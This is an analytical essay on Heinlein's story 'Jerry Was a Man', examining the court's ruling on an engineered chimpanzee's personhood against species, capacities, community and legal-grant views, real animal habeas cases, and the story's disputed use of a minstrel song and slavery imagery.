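# Heinlein's "Jerry Was a Man" and the Personhood of Engineered Beings

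## The story and its trial

"Jerry Was a Man" is a science fiction story of about 9,000 words by the American writer Robert A. Heinlein (1907–1988). A rich woman goes to court to save a talking chimpanzee who has spent his life picking crops. His owners plan to kill him now that he has stopped working. Her side argues that he is a person, and the court rules in her favor. People who write about the law of engineered animals still use the story because of the possible grounds for that ruling.

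### Publication

Heinlein wrote the story in August 1946. The Heinlein Archives' catalogue entry, *Jerry Was a Man*, lists about forty pages of notes and notecards, a newspaper article he kept as research, and drafts under two other titles. "Brother's Keeper" comes from Cain's question in Genesis about whether he must answer for Abel. "The Horse That Wouldn't Fly", also listed as "The Horse Who Wouldn't Fly", fits the comic errand at the start of the plot but does not suggest the trial.

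*Thrilling Wonder Stories*, a fifteen-cent pulp magazine, published Heinlein's story in October 1947 as "Jerry Is a Man". Fantasy Press changed the title to "Jerry Was a Man" in 1953, when it collected the story with three others in *Assignment in Eternity*. *Wonder Story Annual* reprinted the story under its original title that same year, according to Author Wars' *Jerry Is a Man*, a list of the story's printings.

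Some sources get the story's publication details wrong. An audiobook notice in Amazing Stories dates the magazine publication of all four stories to the early 1940s, but a few lines later dates one of the others, "Gulf", to 1949. Law professor Hank Greely's 2012 essay in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* is a useful guide to the plot and the trial. It gives the right month and year but calls the magazine "Amazing Wonder Stories".

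Heinlein rated the story highly. William H. Patterson, in his *Introduction* to the Baen Books edition, writes that Heinlein thought all four stories in the collection were exceptionally important when they first appeared, and that he wanted to call it *Possible Answers*. Reviewers were less enthusiastic. Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, found two of the four entertaining but lightweight and the other two weak.

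### Three meanings of "man"

"Man" in the title can mean a human being, a person in the moral sense, or a legal person, and the story's central question changes depending on which is meant.

A human being is a member of the biological species *Homo sapiens*. A person in the moral sense is a being with the high moral status that people usually grant to human adults. Having moral status means that a being's interests count for their own sake. Killing a person in this sense wrongs that person, whatever its owner or neighbours feel. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Legislatures and courts decide what is a legal person, and they have included many things that are clearly not human. A business corporation, for example, can own property, sign contracts and sue, although it has no body or feelings.

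The law can also treat a person as property. Under slavery, it classed human beings as chattels, meaning movable property that an owner may sell, but this did not reduce what anyone morally owed them. A dog is a different case. Most people think its pain matters for its own sake, but few would call it a person, and the law usually treats it as property while forbidding its owner to torment it.

"Is Jerry a man?" can mean three things. The easiest to settle is whether he is biologically human. He isn't, because he is a neo-chimpanzee, the story's name for a chimpanzee altered to speak and do farm work, and a court ruling can't change that. Whether he is a person in the moral sense is open to argument. Whether he is a legal person is for the court to decide, and it might say yes because it believes he is a moral person or for some quite different reason. Readers who take "man" to mean "human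 being" will think the ruling absurd, while those who take it to mean "legal person" may wonder why it took a trial, since railway companies are already legal persons.

### The Phoenix Breeding Ranch

The story is set in America at an unspecified future date. The rich have personal jets, mobile phones and three-dimensional television, and everybody smokes. Martians, who call themselves the Great Race, have taught humans to alter an animal's heredity, an art the story calls "plasto-biology". The narrator opens by excusing the Martians, arguing that humans would have learned the art anyway and had long ago begun to practice it by breeding the St. Bernard, the Chihuahua and fancy goldfish.

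Greely identifies the technologies on which the plot depends. Surgeons reshape embryos, which artificial wombs make easy to reach, and geneticists rework the chromosomes themselves. That last technique is an inaccurate picture of genetic engineering, but Greely thinks it was a fair guess for a writer working six years before Crick and Watson described the structure of DNA. He suspects that Heinlein's friend Isaac Asimov, a biochemist, had something to do with it. Together, these methods have filled the country with made-to-order animals, which people keep as pets and workers.

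Greely regards this future as detached from Heinlein's other fiction, but Patterson traces plasto-biology into the medicine of the Future History, Heinlein's long sequence of linked stories. He also traces it into the 1982 novel *Friday*, whose heroine was manufactured from the genetic material of 23 donor-parents.

Mrs. Bronson van Vogel is enormously rich, and her husband married into the money. He wants to outdo a man who brought a six-legged dachshund to his club by arriving there on a winged horse. The couple travel to the laboratories of the Phoenix Breeding Ranch to order one. There he learns that a flying horse is biologically impossible, and he has to settle for a winged horse that he can ride only on the ground. Mrs. van Vogel buys an elephant twenty inches tall, with enhanced intelligence, that can read and write.

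On the same visit she meets Jerry, who talks and is very fond of cigarettes. The ranch has retired him from crop-picking, which means he is waiting to be euthanized and turned into dog food.

All of this is legal, and the rest of the story depends on that. If Jerry is property, his owner may put him down as a farmer puts down an old horse. Anti-cruelty laws would not help him much, because they limit an animal's suffering but generally let its owner kill it painlessly. Buying him would not settle the matter either. Mrs. van Vogel could presumably afford every neo-chimpanzee on the premises, but buying them would still treat them as property, and the next one to grow old would be no safer. She wants protection for Jerry and the other altered apes.

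### The lawyers

Her obvious course would be to seek a new statute, since a legislature could forbid the killing of retired neo-chimpanzees without deciding what they are. Heinlein rules this out with a joke about corruption. The Legislative Guild has issued a "fair practices code" that fixes the price of bribes, and lobbyists and their corporate backers think the rates so extortionate that they have stopped pushing legislation. That leaves the courts, which have to work with existing categories. A court can find that Jerry is property or that he is a person, but it has much less freedom than a legislature to invent something in between.

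The story's legal profession parodies the English one. English practice traditionally divides lawyers into solicitors, who deal with clients and prepare cases, and barristers, who argue them in court. Heinlein keeps both, with Sidney Weinberg as the solicitor and Augustus Pomfrey as the barrister. He dresses the barristers in togas and adds a third licensed grade, the "shyster", which in ordinary American speech is an insult for a crooked lawyer. The story's shyster is R. J. "The Real" McCoy, who keeps his office in the pool room of the notorious Three Planets Club and with whom a barrister would be ashamed to be seen.

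McCoy proposes that Mrs. van Vogel go to court and argue that Jerry and his kind are persons and that the law therefore already protects them. The plan is bold because it goes far beyond what she needs, which is a reason why nobody may kill Jerry. McCoy's argument, if it succeeds, would also call into question his owners' right to have worked him in the fields, and with it much of the trade in altered apes.

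### Getting into court

A case of this kind faces a problem before anyone gives evidence. A claimant must be a legal person and must also have standing, the right to bring that particular claim before that court. If Jerry sues in his own name, he must already have the legal personhood he is asking the court to recognize. If Mrs. van Vogel sues, her personhood is not in doubt, but the owners can argue that she has no standing to challenge how they dispose of their own animal.

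Neither difficulty need be fatal. A court can hear a claimant provisionally, assuming for the sake of argument that he may be a person, and decide at the end whether he is. Judges are understandably nervous that the provisional step might seem to concede personhood. In April 2015 a New York court amended an order concerning Hercules and Leo, two research chimpanzees, by striking out the words "writ of habeas corpus". That writ makes a jailer bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention, and issuing it for a chimpanzee looks very much like saying that the chimpanzee is someone the law can free. A report in *Science*, quoted by a reader beneath Greely's Stanford Law School essay, said the change suggested that the court had not decided whether the two animals were legal persons.

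Heinlein's premise makes the problem a little easier because Jerry can talk. A judge who agrees to hear him can learn at least something from him directly, whereas the chimpanzees Hercules and Leo needed humans to speak for them.

### The hearing

In the courtroom scene that closes the story, one side is reluctant to stipulate to the obvious, that is, to accept facts so that the opponent need not prove them. Lawyers routinely stipulate to avoid trying the court's patience. Greely finds the reluctance funny, but it also makes tactical sense. The whole dispute is over which word applies to Jerry, so accepting a harmless-looking description can concede the case. A lawyer who agrees that Jerry "said" something, or that he "worked" for the ranch, has begun to talk about him as if he were an employee.

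A Martian geneticist then compares humans with chimpanzees. He is a clever choice of witness because, unlike a human expert, he has no stake in the answer. To him, the two are closely related terrestrial species, and the gap that looks enormous to a human barrister may look slight. He is also an intelligent being who is not human, and the society holding the trial has learned its most valuable biology from his people. Anyone who argues in that court that only humans can be persons must also deny that he is one.

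The comparison is a weaker argument for Jerry himself, though. Ordinary chimpanzees are also close relatives of human beings, and nobody in the case is asking the court to free them from zoos. If kinship is enough, the ruling should cover every chimpanzee. Otherwise, the difference must lie in what the engineers added, such as Jerry's speech and improved mind, and the court has to look at Jerry himself to judge that. The Martian's evidence does make it hard to keep objecting that the question should never have come up because the species are so far apart.

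The scene also has a dig at the "human" status of corporations, which Greely found timely when writing two years after *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that freed corporations to spend money on political campaigns. The joke contains a real argument that if the law already counts a company as a person, being human cannot be a requirement for legal personhood. Jerry's opponents therefore can't win merely by pointing out that he is an ape.

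They can reply that lawyers made the corporation a person for convenience, so that many investors could own things and answer for debts under a single name, and that it serves the interests of the human beings behind it. Dissolving a company isn't considered homicide, but Mrs. van Vogel wants Jerry to have a right not to be killed. The corporate precedent shows only that the court is free to grant him that right, not why it should.

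### The song and the ruling

Jerry then appears in the clothes of a field worker and sings "Old Folks at Home", the Stephen Foster song better known as "Swanee River", in heavy dialect. In Greely's account, the singing wins the court over. The choice of song, which evokes the plantation, is the most disputed thing in the story. The 2007 television version gave Jerry a different job and a different song, so it is a poor guide to Heinlein's courtroom scene.

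The court decides that Jerry is a man. The decision changes his legal status, so he is no longer something an owner may destroy, but it cannot make him a member of *Homo sapiens*. Whether it also recognises him as a person in the moral sense depends on why the court was persuaded, and it is hard to base a rule on a song. The song might be evidence of feeling, since its words are about longing for home, or of memory, or of having learned a human custom. A sceptic could answer that parrots sing too, and that the song merely charmed the court.

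The reason for the ruling matters a good deal to the other altered apes. McCoy planned to protect all of them, but a judgment about Jerry can reach the others only as a precedent, through later courts that treat like cases alike. Those courts have to know which similarities to Jerry count. A neo-chimpanzee who can talk but cannot carry a tune might be protected under one reading of the ruling and killed for dog food under another.

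Greely notices that no one in the story seems to wonder about the elephant's status, although it can read and write. If intelligence is what makes Jerry a person, the elephant's claim looks about as good as his. Yet Mrs. van Vogel, who went to court to stop the ranch from treating Jerry as livestock, bought the elephant there as a pet.

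## What would make Jerry a person

Heinlein's court could have called Jerry a man for any of several reasons, and not all of them would apply to the elephant. Real judges have faced a similar question since December 2013, when the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit that brings lawsuits for animals, petitioned for habeas corpus on behalf of Tommy, a chimpanzee who lived in a small cage on a used trailer lot in Gloversville, New York. The group soon filed petitions for Kiko, whose owners kept him in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls, and for the research chimpanzees Hercules and Leo.

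These petitions resemble McCoy's plan more than an ordinary animal welfare case. Fahey (2026), a retired judge of New York's highest court, discusses them in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey*, which supports two elephants in Honolulu. He notes that the group claimed that chimpanzees have a right to liberty and that holding them at all was unlawful. It did not accuse Tommy's or Kiko's owners of cruelty or ask for better cages.

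In February 2018 seventeen philosophers submitted their own brief in the New York cases, and thirteen of them later expanded it into a book. In *Chimpanzee Rights*, Andrews, Comstock and colleagues argue that the judges kept changing what they meant by "person" partway through an argument. They distinguish four conceptions of personhood: belonging to the human species, taking part in a social contract, belonging to a community, and having certain capacities. The contract and community conceptions both base personhood on dealings with others, so they can be grouped as a community view. Covering corporations requires another position, the legal-grant view, under which the law may make anything a person if treating it as one is useful or just.

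### The species view

On the species view, every human being is a person and nothing else is, except through some connection with human beings. Its great merit is that nobody has to pass a test. A newborn baby, a patient in a coma and a law professor are all persons because they are human, and no argument about their abilities can change that.

It also fits the everyday meaning of the word, which matters to judges reading a statute. In January 2026, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, Hawaii's Intermediate Court of Appeals rejected a habeas petition for Mari and Vaigai, the Honolulu elephants. The presiding judge, Hiraoka (2026), saw no need to define "person" because its plain meaning leaves out animals. One of the precedents was a 1980 theft case in which the defendant argued that stealing was the lesser evil, and the court refused to count a dolphin as "any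 other person."

A Michigan appeals court had reached the same result in October 2025 for seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo. Ackerman (2025) wrote for the panel in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* that English common law limited personhood to human beings and treated animals as property. Ackerman also raised the practical concern that an exception for intelligent animals would have no natural stopping point, since, as the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes observed, "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

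On this view, Jerry loses as soon as someone establishes that he is an ape. His speech, his song and the Martian's evidence of kinship are irrelevant. Ackerman quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who traced the human right to own animals to God's grant of dominion "over every living thing that moveth upon the earth".

Andrews and colleagues object that biologists have given up the idea that species have essences, so there is no "human nature" on which to ground personhood. They add that people have used the same kind of biological thinking to rank human groups. The first objection has little force for an ordinary chimpanzee, which is clearly not human even if the boundary between species is blurred. It has more force at the Phoenix Breeding Ranch, where geneticists rework chromosomes to order. Suppose one customer wanted an ape with a tenth of its chromosomes replaced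 by human ones, and the next wanted half. If personhood depended on being human, customers' orders would determine which animals the ranch could kill.

A defender of the species view also has to say why species matters. If it matters because human beings typically think, plan and love, then those abilities are what count, and Jerry has at least some of them. If the defender says that species matters in itself, Jerry could reasonably ask for a better answer.

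### The capacities view

People who hold the capacities view argue that killing or caging a being thwarts what it wants and plans, so its ability to want and plan is what should count, whatever kind of body it has. Fahey, who shares this view, argues that habeas corpus protection should depend on a being's intrinsic nature, particularly its autonomy and capacity for self-determination.

The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear the chimpanzees' appeal in July 2026, over one dissent. Welch (2026), dissenting in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, cites seemingly undisputed evidence that chimpanzees are self-aware, plan for the future and grieve, and retells a story about Bruno, a caged chimpanzee who had learned American Sign Language. When the researcher Mark Bodamer asked for his name, Bruno signed "KEY OUT". Bodamer signed back that he couldn't, and Bruno walked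 to the back of his cage. Wanting the door open and knowing whom to ask is a good part of what people mean by autonomy, even if, as a sceptic could reply, Bruno had merely learned which signs go with open doors.

Jerry has a much stronger case than Bruno because he can explain himself in speech. But it is hard to say which ability counts and how much of it is enough. If feeling is enough, Jerry is a person, but so is every dog. If the test is self-awareness and planning, Jerry passes, but if Welch's evidence is right, ordinary chimpanzees do too, and Jerry would pass without the engineers' work. A test of language and reasoning would include Jerry and the elephant but exclude human infants and some disabled adults. The writer Sunaura Taylor, whom Andrews and colleagues quote, argues that relying on typical human abilities harms disabled people as well as animals.

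The obvious fix is to treat these abilities as sufficient for personhood but not necessary. Jerry then qualifies because of what he can do, and an infant may qualify in some other way. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't explain what that other way is.

### Testimony and lies

Jerry can speak, so his lawyers seem to have a quick way to argue that he is a person. They could put him on the witness stand and show that he understands the questions and answers truthfully.

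The inference from being a competent witness to being a person is weak. Competence isn't necessary for personhood, since an infant cannot testify and killing one is still homicide. It is not clearly sufficient either. To get reliable evidence, courts want witnesses who can perceive, remember, report and understand the importance of telling the truth. A being might in principle meet that standard without caring what happened to it. On the capacities view, testimony would still help Jerry, but mainly through what he said. An account of what he wanted would matter more than an accurate count of the rows he had picked.

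The 2007 television version, part of the ABC series *Masters of Science Fiction*, relies on less flattering evidence. Its Jerry is a manufactured worker, or "Joe", whose job is clearing mines. His lawyer points out that Jerry likes singing "Jingle Bells" and that he tells a lie to get a cigarette. The lawyer's most important exhibit is a video of Jerry steering away from a mine so that it blows up a fellow minesweeper instead.

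Jerry's lie is better evidence of a mind than a truthful answer would be, because a truthful answer can be a trained response. A real lie requires Jerry to want something and to have some idea that he can make someone believe something false. Even so, an animal might learn that a certain sound brings a cigarette without having any such idea.

Self-preservation alone shows little, because nearly every animal runs from danger. Letting someone else take the blast is more impressive because it suggests foresight. But the film is an odd thing for Jerry's lawyer to show a court. If Jerry is a person, the other Joe presumably was too, and the film shows something close to a murder. Anyone who thinks persons must be able to live by shared rules would find that alarming.

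### The community view

One version of the community view treats personhood as part of a bargain in which each member of society gives up some freedom and accepts the law in return for its protection. On this view, a being that cannot accept the duties has no claim to the rights.

A New York appeals court used this argument against Tommy in 2014. It held that giving chimpanzees legal rights would be inappropriate because they cannot bear legal duties or answer for their actions in law. New York's highest court reasoned the same way in 2022 about Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In a passage Ackerman quotes, the majority said that the human species can accept responsibilities, while animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively". Ackerman also quotes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought we cannot make covenants with beasts because they do not understand our speech.

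Jerry understands our speech, so Hobbes's reason does not apply to him. He has spent his life doing the work people gave him, and somebody could presumably teach him not to steal. The field worker's clothes he wears in court are irrelevant on the species view, but they are relevant evidence here. The duties argument has done more than any other to defeat personhood claims for real chimpanzees, but it might well fail against Jerry's.

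The standard reply is that many human beings, such as infants and adults with advanced dementia, have rights even though they cannot bear duties either. Welch concludes that the argument fails because it would deny habeas corpus to people who cannot make decisions for themselves. The dissent also draws on a brief by Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who say that no classical social contract theorist derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, for instance, thought people had natural rights before there was any government.

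Judges have tried to answer the point about infants. A second New York appeals court, ruling on Tommy and Kiko in 2017, acknowledged that some humans cannot bear duties but held that they are still "members of the human community". The majority in Happy's case looked at the capacities of the species as a whole. Both answers protect the infant, but only by basing personhood on membership in a group instead of on duties. Andrews and colleagues object to this kind of switch. A better defence might be that the bargain covers whole lives, including those of a child who will one day have duties and an old man who used to have them. That still leaves out someone born with a disability so severe that they will never have any.

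Judges Jenny Rivera and Rowan Wilson dissented in Happy's case. One argument in dissent was that courts had already widened habeas corpus to help abused women, children and enslaved people, and could widen it again for an elephant. The majority rejected this argument, and the comparison with slavery is itself disputed. Fahey, who had retired before the court heard the case, calls both dissents compelling and denies that a right to liberty must depend on bearing duties.

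Another version of the community view bases personhood on social ties instead of bargains. Jerry has worked among people, talks and smokes with them, and knows one of their songs. Andrews and colleagues think that even Tommy and Kiko can qualify if community is properly understood. A weakness of this view is that a community can expel its members. The ranch made Jerry part of its workforce, then set him aside to be killed for dog food. A neo-chimpanzee who never met a sympathetic heiress would have the same mind and fear of death as Jerry, but fewer people to vouch for him.

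### The legal-grant view

Blackstone wrote of "artificial" persons, which human laws create for the purposes of society and government. On the legal-grant view, the law creates all legal persons in this way. Jerry is a legal person only if the law has made him one, just as a shop is licensed only if someone has given it a licence. The Nonhuman Rights Project likewise complains that Hawaii's courts mistook a legal term for the everyday word. Hiraoka rejected the group's argument that "person" in the habeas statute is only a placeholder, because every word in a statute must have some effect.

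The joke about corporations in Heinlein's courtroom is the best evidence for this view, and the Michigan ruling contains a version of it, presumably unintended. Ackerman held that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an organization, "plainly qualifies" as a person who may bring a habeas case on a prisoner's behalf, but that the chimpanzees were not persons for whom it could bring one.

Like the corporate precedent, the legal-grant view allows Heinlein's court to protect Jerry but gives it no reason to. It also doesn't specify who should grant personhood, and real courts have tended to think that the decision belongs to someone other than them.

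- **Hercules and Leo.** The 2015 order in their case required their custodians to justify holding them. It was the first such order in the group's campaign, according to a statement quoted beneath Greely's Stanford Law School essay. After amending the order, the judge refused the petition, partly because a lower court could not overturn precedent, but called efforts to win rights for chimpanzees "understandable".
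- **The Michigan chimpanzees.** The appeals court said that only the state's Supreme Court could change the common law. The Supreme Court then said, in one sentence, that it was not persuaded it should review the questions. Welch's dissent pointed out that the legislature could still act. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) asked the court in August to think again.
- **Mari and Vaigai.** Two of the three Hawaii appeals judges wrote separately to say that, however much they might sympathize with the elephants, the group should take its case to the legislature.

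The Hawaii Veterinary Medical Association and American Veterinary Medical Association (2026) also want the Hawaii legislature to decide, and warn that a ruling for the elephants could make it harder for owners, from zoos to families, to care for their animals. The state's Supreme Court heard the case on November 9, 2026. In *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, Angarone (2026) reports that the lawyer arguing for the elephants asked the justices only to declare the animals eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free. blooloop's *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the city called the request "a sweeping pronouncement". The court has not yet ruled.

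Hiraoka also refused because the group wanted to move its elephants to a sanctuary, and habeas corpus exists to release prisoners, not to transfer them from one form of confinement to another. The Colorado Supreme Court had used the same reasoning in 2025. This reasoning would not defeat Jerry's case, since his complaint is that the ranch intends to kill him. It could become a problem once he had won and someone had to decide where he would live.

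### The elephant, the infant and the corporation

The four views look more different once they have to deal with someone other than Jerry.

| | Species view | Capacities view | Community view | Legal-grant view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jerry** | No | Yes, on most tests | Probably, since he can follow rules and has worked among people | Yes, once the court rules for him |
| **The elephant** | No | Yes, on most tests | Unclear, since it lives with people as a pet | Not yet |
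| **A human infant** | Yes | Yes if feeling is enough, no if reasoning is required | Yes by belonging, no by bearing duties | Yes |
| **A corporation** | Only through the humans behind it | No | It bears duties, but is nobody's companion | Yes |

In the last two rows, the corporation easily passes the duties test and the infant fails it. This is a strange result, because few people would conclude that the corporation has a better claim than the infant to a right not to be killed.

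The elephant is hard to distinguish from Jerry by ability. Reading and writing require memory, attention and a grasp of symbols, and an elephant that can write could give evidence as well as a chimpanzee that can talk. On the capacities view, a court that ruled for Jerry but not the elephant would need to identify an ability that Jerry has and the elephant lacks. Speech alone is a poor choice, because a human being who can write but not talk is still a person.

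The reason nobody asks may be innocent, since courts decide the disputes people bring to them and nobody is threatening to kill Mrs. van Vogel's pet. But she could sell it at any time, and under the law as it stood before the trial, its next owner could have it put down.

A less comfortable explanation is that Jerry looks and sounds more human. He has hands, a voice and clothes, and he can sing. If that moved the court, it relied on resemblance, which is a poor guide to what goes on in an animal's mind. The difference between Jerry and the elephant matters more on the community view, because he had a job and the elephant is a rich woman's novelty. But judging them this way would be unfair to the elephant, which did not choose its size or its role.

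### Where the views part

Only the species view rules Jerry out for certain, so he is not the best case for separating the four views. They disagree more sharply about whether a being can be judged by the abilities of its kind instead of its own. The majority in Happy's case credited every human with the abilities of the species. Much of the Nonhuman Rights Project's evidence also concerns chimpanzees or elephants in general, but the group uses it as evidence about the individual. The difference would matter for a neo-chimpanzee on whom the engineering had failed. On the capacities view, he would have no better claim than an ordinary chimpanzee, because he would have no more ability. A judge who went by kinds could still protect him because other neo-chimpanzees can talk.

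The capacities view and the legal-grant view also differ on whether a court can be mistaken. If Heinlein's judge had ruled against Jerry, someone who holds the capacities view would say that the judge had got the facts about Jerry wrong or missed their importance. On the legal-grant view, the ruling would have settled that Jerry was not a legal person. People could still call the ruling cruel or foolish and campaign to change the law, but Jerry would probably have been killed and made into dog food by then.

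## The comparison with slavery

American courts had wrongly treated millions of human beings as property, and a court that called Jerry property could be making the same mistake. Heinlein brings this history into the trial with Jerry's field clothes and his performance of "Old Folks at Home". Some readers think the scene condemns slavery and others think it insults the people who suffered it, but it may well do both.

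### The song

Stephen Foster, a white songwriter from Pennsylvania, wrote the song for the minstrel stage and published it in 1851, though some summaries of the story call it an old slave ballad. Minstrel shows were among the most popular entertainments in nineteenth-century America. White performers blackened their faces with burnt cork and played comic or sentimental Black characters in a made-up dialect. The man in Foster's song is wandering far from home and "still longing for de old plantation". His longing is a white songwriter's idea of how a Black man would feel about the place where someone had owned him.

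Most readers in 1947 would have known the song, which Florida had made its state song in 1935. *Gone with the Wind*, which Greely remembers for its happy slaves, had been in cinemas eight years before, and the radio comedy *Amos 'n' Andy*, whose white stars voiced Black characters, would soon move to television. Most readers would have understood that Jerry's clothes and dialect stood for a Black field hand, and many would have found the figure touching.

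The song's lyrics fit Jerry's situation badly. If he longed for the old plantation, he would be asking to go back to the people who planned to kill him. The scene works only if the court hears the homesickness and forgets what sort of home it was, as most white audiences probably always had.

### Stoddard and Greely

William Stoddard, who reviews Heinlein's books for the website Troynovant, defended the scene in a comment beneath Greely's Stanford Law School essay. He thinks Heinlein picked the song so that nobody could miss the parallel with race. Its lyrics belonged to the popular stereotype of Black Americans, so when Jerry sings them, McCoy is equating ownership of Jerry with ownership of a slave. Anyone who knows slavery was wrong should then see that owning Jerry is wrong too. Stoddard grants that the device is heavy-handed by today's standards, but says Heinlein wasn't writing for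 a subtle audience.

The story's titles give the comparison with slavery some support outside the courtroom scene. Heinlein's draft title, "Brother's Keeper", suggests that human beings owe Jerry what they owe a brother. Together, the draft and published titles recall "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", the motto of the British campaign against the slave trade, though the resemblance may be accidental.

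The setting supports Stoddard's case too. Heinlein's later novel *Citizen of the Galaxy* opens in a slave market on a distant planet, in a society modelled on cultures of the Middle East, India and China. The reviewer in *Duty and Dystopia* (2019) calls this the easy way out, having assumed as a young reader that "foreigners" would naturally do such things. American readers of "Jerry Was a Man" can't dismiss slavery as something foreigners do, because the story takes place in their own country and Jerry sings one of their favourite songs.

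Greely worried instead about the implied similarity between Black farm workers and neo-chimpanzees, which he wrote in the essay made him "more than cringe". Replying to Stoddard, he doubted that readers in the 1940s were any less subtle than readers now. He thought their culture let them accept that neo-chimpanzees were like Black slaves without objecting to the converse, that Black slaves were like chimpanzees. The converse was hardly far-fetched, because racists had been comparing Black people to apes for generations, often to excuse enslaving them.

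Comparing Jerry to enslaved people also compares them to him, so it matters in what respect they are said to be alike. Saying that slaveholders treated people as livestock accuses the slaveholders and insults nobody else. It is likewise harmless to say that Jerry's owners, like slaveholders, took his labor and claimed the right to dispose of him. The comparison becomes an insult when it concerns what Jerry and the enslaved were like. Jerry's clothes and dialect present the court with an ape who looks and sounds like a Black field hand, which is the likeness racists claimed. Greely is right about the scene's effect, though Stoddard is probably right about what Heinlein meant.

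### Heinlein's politics and other fiction

Greely doubts that Heinlein meant to be racist. Heinlein had been active in the non-communist left only a few years earlier and had worked hard in the California campaigns of the socialist novelist Upton Sinclair. Greely identifies the heroes of two of Heinlein's 1950s novels for young readers as Black: Henry Gladstone Kiku, a senior Kenyan official in *The Star Beast*, and, less obviously, Rod Walker, the teenage hero of *Tunnel in the Sky*.

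Other evidence supports this. In *Robert Heinlein writes letters to editors and librarians*, Holbo (2017) describes Heinlein insisting to his editors on including minority characters. Heinlein had also written about slavery before "Jerry", in his 1941 story "Logic of Empire". In that story, a lawyer who doubts that there is slavery on Venus "has his nose rubbed in the fact", as the critic Alexei Panshin puts it.

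The evidence that Walker is Black is weaker than it looks. It rests partly on the novel's hints of a romance between him and a Zulu girl, and on the assumption that Heinlein could not have shown an interracial couple. But in a 2019 review of the critic Farah Mendlesohn's study *The Pleasant Profession of Robert A. Heinlein*, Stoddard points out that the girl's diary implies at least one interracial pairing.

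*Farnham's Freehold* (1964) is harder to defend. A white family and Joe, their Black servant, survive a nuclear war and find themselves two thousand years in the future, in a country whose Black rulers keep white slaves and eat them. Stoddard compares this reversal to a mathematician's "without loss of generality". If it is wrong for A to enslave B, it is equally wrong for B to enslave A, so white readers who are disgusted by the imagined society ought to be disgusted by the real one.

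Farnham protests that Joe had been a decently treated employee. Joe asks whether Farnham has ever crossed Alabama by bus as a Black man, and tells him to shut up. Joe's next words gave Westfahl's *You Don't Know What You Are Talking About* (1997), a chapter on Heinlein and the racism of American science fiction, its title. In Troynovant's *Farnham's Freehold*, Stoddard argues that Heinlein wants readers to share Joe's anger even while they see his accommodation with the new rulers as corrupt. The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein and Racism* (2001) takes the moral to be that racism damages everyone on both sides.

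Greely made this defence himself in the 1960s, but he thinks Heinlein overdid the reversal. The Black masters eat their slaves, and they castrate the men or cut off their thumbs. That is worse than what white Americans generally did, and it matches old European fantasies about Africans. The reversal is therefore not the even swap that a "without loss of generality" argument needs. The reviewer James Nicoll also treats the slavery and cannibalism as the novel's obvious problem. "Jerry" has the same fault to a lesser degree, because Heinlein illustrates a sound argument against racism with images that a racist would enjoy.

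According to Stoddard's review, Mendlesohn accepts that Heinlein did not intend *Farnham's Freehold* as racist, but concludes that it must be read as an attack on Black people because most science fiction readers will take it that way. Stoddard objects that this makes the book a failure at persuasion rather than a racist work. Salon Futura's *The Pleasant Profession of Robert A Heinlein* reports Mendlesohn's wider finding that Heinlein was largely unaware of the racist assumptions he had grown up with, and that they entered his work even when he was trying to be liberal. Greely says much the same of Heinlein, who was born in Missouri in 1907. Such unnoticed assumptions are the most convincing explanation of Jerry's song. The second edition of Mendlesohn's *The Pleasant Profession of Robert A. Heinlein*, due in January 2027, has a chapter on racism and anti-racism.

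Greely also suggests seeing the scene as a relic of a time when entertainers used broad racial stereotypes unthinkingly. But some people were already questioning them. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 14* discusses a 1950 article, "Stereotypes Are Dangerous", in which the science fiction writer Chandler Davis argued that stock racial types reinforced racist attitudes, however familiar they were. Davis also objected to stories that avoided race altogether, so he might have given Heinlein some credit for raising the subject.

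Heinlein's use of an ape followed a common practice in magazine science fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Race in SF*, which does not mention "Jerry", explains that most magazine editors found direct stories about race too sensitive and preferred parables about aliens. Androids and uplifted animals served the same purpose. These parables let writers attack prejudice in magazines that might have rejected a story about racism in Alabama. But they often made the victims nonhuman, which is awkward when the prejudice consists of denying that the victims are human.

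### The argument without the song

McCoy could have made his comparison without any singing, by reading the court an old bill of sale for a human being. His argument would then go like this:

1. American law once treated enslaved people as chattels, although they were persons in the moral sense.
2. Slavery's defenders appealed to the owners' property rights, the profits of the plantations and the appearance of the people they enslaved.
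3. Jerry's owners can appeal to the same things. They own him, keeping him alive costs money now that he has stopped working, and he looks like an ape.
4. So none of these things shows that Jerry is not a person.

The argument is good because enslaved people were owned, exploited for profit and set apart by their appearance, yet they were plainly persons, so none of these can be what separates a person from property.

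It also suggests an answer to the more benevolent-sounding defence that ownership benefits those who are owned. According to the SF Encyclopedia, John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who had published much of Heinlein's early work, told the writer Joseph Green that slavery had given Black people in the South a higher standard of living than they had had in Africa. The Phoenix Breeding Ranch could likewise point out that Jerry would never have existed without it and has probably eaten better than a wild chimpanzee. But giving children life and regular meals does not entitle parents to sell them or have them killed.

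The argument cannot show that Jerry is a person, because people sometimes hold true beliefs for bad reasons. A farmer might say that his tractor is property because he paid for it, needs it for the harvest and can see that it looks nothing like him. These are the slaveholder's reasons, but the farmer is right that the tractor is property. McCoy also needs to show that Jerry has whatever it was about enslaved people that made slavery a wrong to them.

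The comparison with slavery can't show that Jerry has the mental capacities of a person. Slaveholders made false claims about the minds of the people they enslaved. They had every chance to know the claims were false, since their own courts tried enslaved people for crimes, which makes no sense if the accused is livestock. The ranch's claims about Jerry's mind, however, might be true, and on the capacities view the court can only find out by examining him.

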